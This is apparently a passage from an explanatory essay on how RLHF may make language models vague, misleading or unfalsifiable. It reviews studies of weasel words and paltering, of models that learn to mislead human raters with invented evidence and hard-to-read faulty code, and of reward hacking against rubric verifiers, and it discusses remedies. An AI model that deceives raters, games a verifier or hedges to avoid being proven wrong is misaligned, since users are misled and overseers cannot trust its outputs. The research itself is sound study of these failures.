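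Weasel words also became 26.8 percent more frequent. In one example, a customer asked which televisions had HDR, a feature that improves contrast, but none of the listings specified it. Before RLHF, the assistant admitted this and suggested checking the product page. Afterwards, it said that two models were "likely" to have HDR and "might" meet the customer's requirement. The assistant could defend "might" even if neither model had HDR.

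The rise in definite claims is what the hypothesis predicts when raters can't see errors. A customer who rates the assistant straight away hasn't found out whether the microwave has the button, so a false claim doesn't lower the rating. The rise in weasel words needs another explanation. The assistant may have learned to encourage the customer, sometimes with a definite claim and sometimes with a "might", because both please a customer more than "the listing doesn't specify". The two increases may also overlap, because a judge sorting replies into positive, negative and uncertain could count "likely to have HDR" as positive.

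The trained models didn't seem confused about the facts. Liang and colleagues asked them separately whether a product had the feature, and used the probability the models gave to "yes" as an estimate of their beliefs. The researchers calculated a "Bullshit Index", which is 1 minus the absolute correlation between these beliefs and the models' claims to customers. An index of 0 means the claims follow the beliefs closely (or always contradict them), and 1 means they are unrelated. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. This is a different fault from vagueness, since a model's claims can be precise and still be unrelated to its beliefs.

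Liang and colleagues also estimated how much each kind of misleading language worsened customers' purchases, and weasel words did less harm than paltering, which means misleading people with true statements that leave something out. Weasel words had a small harmful effect of −0.15 on their measure before RLHF and an effect of +0.04 afterwards, which was not distinguishable from zero. The effect of paltering went from −0.49 to −0.89.

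RLHF had smaller effects in tests outside the shop. It increased weasel words by about 9.9 percent across 2,400 scenarios in which assistants gave advice or recommended products, and by about 9.8 percent on political questions. Weasel words were also the most common kind of misleading language in all five larger models tested on politics, which included GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On questions of political opinion, the share of answers containing them ranged from 36 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 83 percent for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini's share rose to 91 percent on questions that raised conspiracy theories in bad faith.

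The results for the five larger models don't show that RLHF was the cause, because the models weren't compared with versions that hadn't had it. Qualified wording is often appropriate on political questions that depend on values. A model can also become more evasive without new training. When a prompt asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve both a user and a company with conflicting interests, its use of weasel words rose by 13.9 percent.

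People also barely agree on what weasel words are. Groups of ten people looked for them in 30 replies, and their agreement was close to chance (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03). The language model that produced the main figures matched the majority on 83.3 percent of the replies. However, the raters found weasel words in most replies, so answering "yes" nearly every time would also have scored well. In a second study, people who saw the model's reasoning agreed with the model 90 percent of the time, but the reasoning may have influenced them.

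The judge's instructions also counted ordinary qualifiers such as "might" and "could" as weasel words. Like the hedging graders, the judge measured a style of wording. The 26.8 percent rise is therefore evidence that RLHF made the assistant's language more evasive, but it doesn't show how many answers were unfalsifiable.

### Wrong answers that are harder to catch

Vague wording is only one way to keep raters from seeing an error. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two tasks in which a model couldn't be vague about its conclusion. In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a computer program. Raters had three minutes to judge an answer and ten minutes to judge a program.

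RLHF made people more likely to approve the models' work, but barely improved the work itself. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers:

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

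After RLHF, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and their invented evidence more convincing. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the simple tests that people wrote. People put in no less effort, and they spent slightly longer on the programs.

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) challenged how the researchers had trained these models. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the training code cut them off after 482. In roughly 86 to 88 percent of cases, the remaining text didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the story at all, so they could only score whether an argument sounded right. The critics also found that their retrained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

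The critics then repeated the training for the general reward model with full stories, a newer language model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, although its accuracy no longer fell as its reward increased. The missing text therefore explains much, but not all, of the difference.

This is a serious problem for the story results. It doesn't refute the whole study, because the critics didn't repeat the human ratings or retrain the models on the other two tasks. They did find that the training had cut off about a third of the programming problems. The original study's first author told them that the reward models weren't given the story because human judges in earlier work hadn't been given the full story either.

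The flawed set-up is a better model of forecasting than of reading comprehension. Before a central bank's meeting, neither the model nor the reward model can look up the decision. If persuasive arguments win when nobody can check the answer, a model trained on forecasts could learn to sound convincing without learning to predict. The experiment can't show whether that model's forecasts would be definite or vague, because the models tested had to choose an answer.

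### Rewards built from checklists

Some developers now replace a single overall score with a rubric, a list of criteria written for each question. A language model called a verifier checks which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is usually a weighted sum of the results. This could discourage vagueness, since a criterion can require a specific fact, but only if the verifier detects when that fact is missing.

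In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak verifier (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results.

With the weak verifier, the trained model learned to get credit for criteria it hadn't met. Early in the medical training, all three checking models rejected 39 percent of the criteria for which the model had newly gained credit, and by the end they rejected 65 percent. With the strong verifier, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 percent.

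Some of these mistakes would help a vague answer. In 21.1 percent of the 53,447 credits that all three checking models rejected, a verifier had accepted the right broad topic in place of the precise claim. In another 17.9 percent, it had inferred a claim the answer never made. For example, if a criterion required the answer to predict a cut, such a verifier could accept "Weak hiring will weigh on the bank's decision."

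Even the strong verifier didn't guarantee better answers. On the medical questions, the three checking models preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4 percent when they judged the same answers without it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

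One likely reason for the decline is that 90.2 percent of the rubrics' weight went to things an answer should contain, and only 8.6 percent to avoiding errors and other faults. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, including more false ones, so its answers were worse but no less falsifiable. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each training set-up only once and didn't prove that this weighting caused the decline.

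*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to scoring answers by a weighted sum of criteria. An answer that misses the most important decision can make up the lost points on easier criteria, such as a reminder to drink water. On medical questions, training on such a score raised Qwen3-4B's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1. Doctors had written separate criteria for whether an answer gets the main decision right for the patient, and the model's score on those fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In one emergency, the trained model didn't mention calling 911 until more than 2,000 characters into its answer.

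Before any training, the researchers also edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases to see how each change affected the reward. Naming a concrete item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Naming only the topic lowered it by 0.4, and removing the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9. For comparison, a harmless rewording changed it by about 1 point. This is evidence against the idea that such rewards increase with vagueness itself. They increase when an answer includes specific terms, even if it lacks a clear recommendation.

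Such an answer can still be hard to prove wrong. If a reply mentions an infection, a reaction to a vaccine and dehydration, and recommends rest, fluids and perhaps a doctor, most outcomes will match some part of it. It is similar to "It could be a cut, a hold or a raise", but longer and more technical.

To address this, the researchers grouped related criteria and gave credit for a group only if the answer met all of them. They also gave each group a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels its credit. These changes raised the score on the doctors' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1, and the rubric score from 32.1 to 35.0. For forecasts, a failure clause could cancel the credit if the reply would fit every outcome, though nobody in these studies tried this.

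### Counterexamples, later feedback and rewards for being right

Developers can also correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues took existing pairs in which neither answer was vague and had GPT-4o make the rejected answer vague. They then trained the reward models on 1,000 such pairs to prefer the original winner to the vague version. The reward models' preference for vague answers fell by 29.8 percentage points (95 percent interval 16.5 to 43.2), and their disagreement with people fell by 22.7 points (9.4 to 36.0). Their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

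These are large improvements for a method that requires few resources. But the researchers didn't train a language model with the corrected reward models, so they didn't show that its answers would become more specific. A correction can also go too far. The reward models already favored sycophantic answers less often than people did, and similar training against sycophancy slightly increased their disagreement with people, from 40.6 to 44.4 percent.

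For unfalsifiable answers, a developer could draw the counterexamples from acceptance tables. The developer could pair an answer that rules out some outcomes with a rewrite that the judge accepts under every outcome, and train the reward model to prefer the first. The training would also need pairs in which "70 percent for a cut" is preferred to "The bank will cut", and "I don't know" to an invented fact. Otherwise the reward model might learn to penalize honest uncertainty, as the one Zhou and colleagues tested did.

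Another remedy is to collect feedback after people have seen the consequences. An earlier paper by some of the researchers behind *Machine Bullshit* proposed simulating this hindsight. Hindsight feedback should work well against false claims about microwaves, because a customer who finds no quick-start button will give the assistant a low rating.

Having raters wait until the outcome is known could favor unfalsifiable answers even more. Raters can then see the errors in definite forecasts but will find none in "The bank will respond to the data". In the example at the start of this section, waiting until after the meeting reduced the definite forecast's win rate from 60 to 40 percent. Raters would need to answer a different question, such as whether the forecast helped them make a better decision than they would have made without it. A borrower choosing between a fixed and a variable mortgage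 would get little help from an answer that fits every decision by the bank.

Developers can also reward the model for being right instead of for winning human approval. Wen and colleagues did this as a check on their experiment, rewarding models for matching the correct answers or passing full sets of program tests. The models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often than after ordinary RLHF. Turtel and colleagues improved a model's forecasts by rewarding it with proper scoring rules.

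The format required the model to commit to an answer or program in one case and to a probability in the other. If a developer rewards free text whenever a lenient judge accepts it as correct, an unfalsifiable answer receives the full reward every time, and training will favor it more strongly than training on human preferences would. Subtracting the answer's baseline chance of being accepted from the reward removes this advantage.

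### A test before and after RLHF

The effect of RLHF on unfalsifiable answers is an open question. None of these studies measured whether a judge would accept a model's answers under every outcome, before and after RLHF. They measured related things, such as whether a reward model scores broad overviews higher, how often weasel words appear, or how often people accept a wrong answer.

Testing directly whether RLHF makes unfalsifiable answers more common wouldn't be difficult. An evaluator could put 1,000 three-outcome questions to the same model before and after RLHF and fill in an acceptance table for every answer, which would take 6,000 judging runs. If the share of unfalsifiable answers rose from 10 to 15 percent, the difference would be about 3.4 times its standard error, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. The evaluator should count open abstentions separately, because RLHF could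 replace "I don't know" with a vague claim without changing how often the model gives an answer that could turn out wrong.

The evaluator could also score the earlier model's answers with the reward model. If the unfalsifiable answers score higher on average, then by Shapira and colleagues' reasoning, RLHF should at first make them more common.

To test the hypothesis about visible errors, the evaluator would need two groups of raters to choose between the same pairs of answers, one before the outcome was known and one afterwards. If people avoid unfalsifiable answers until they can see which definite ones were wrong, the second group should choose unfalsifiable answers more often.
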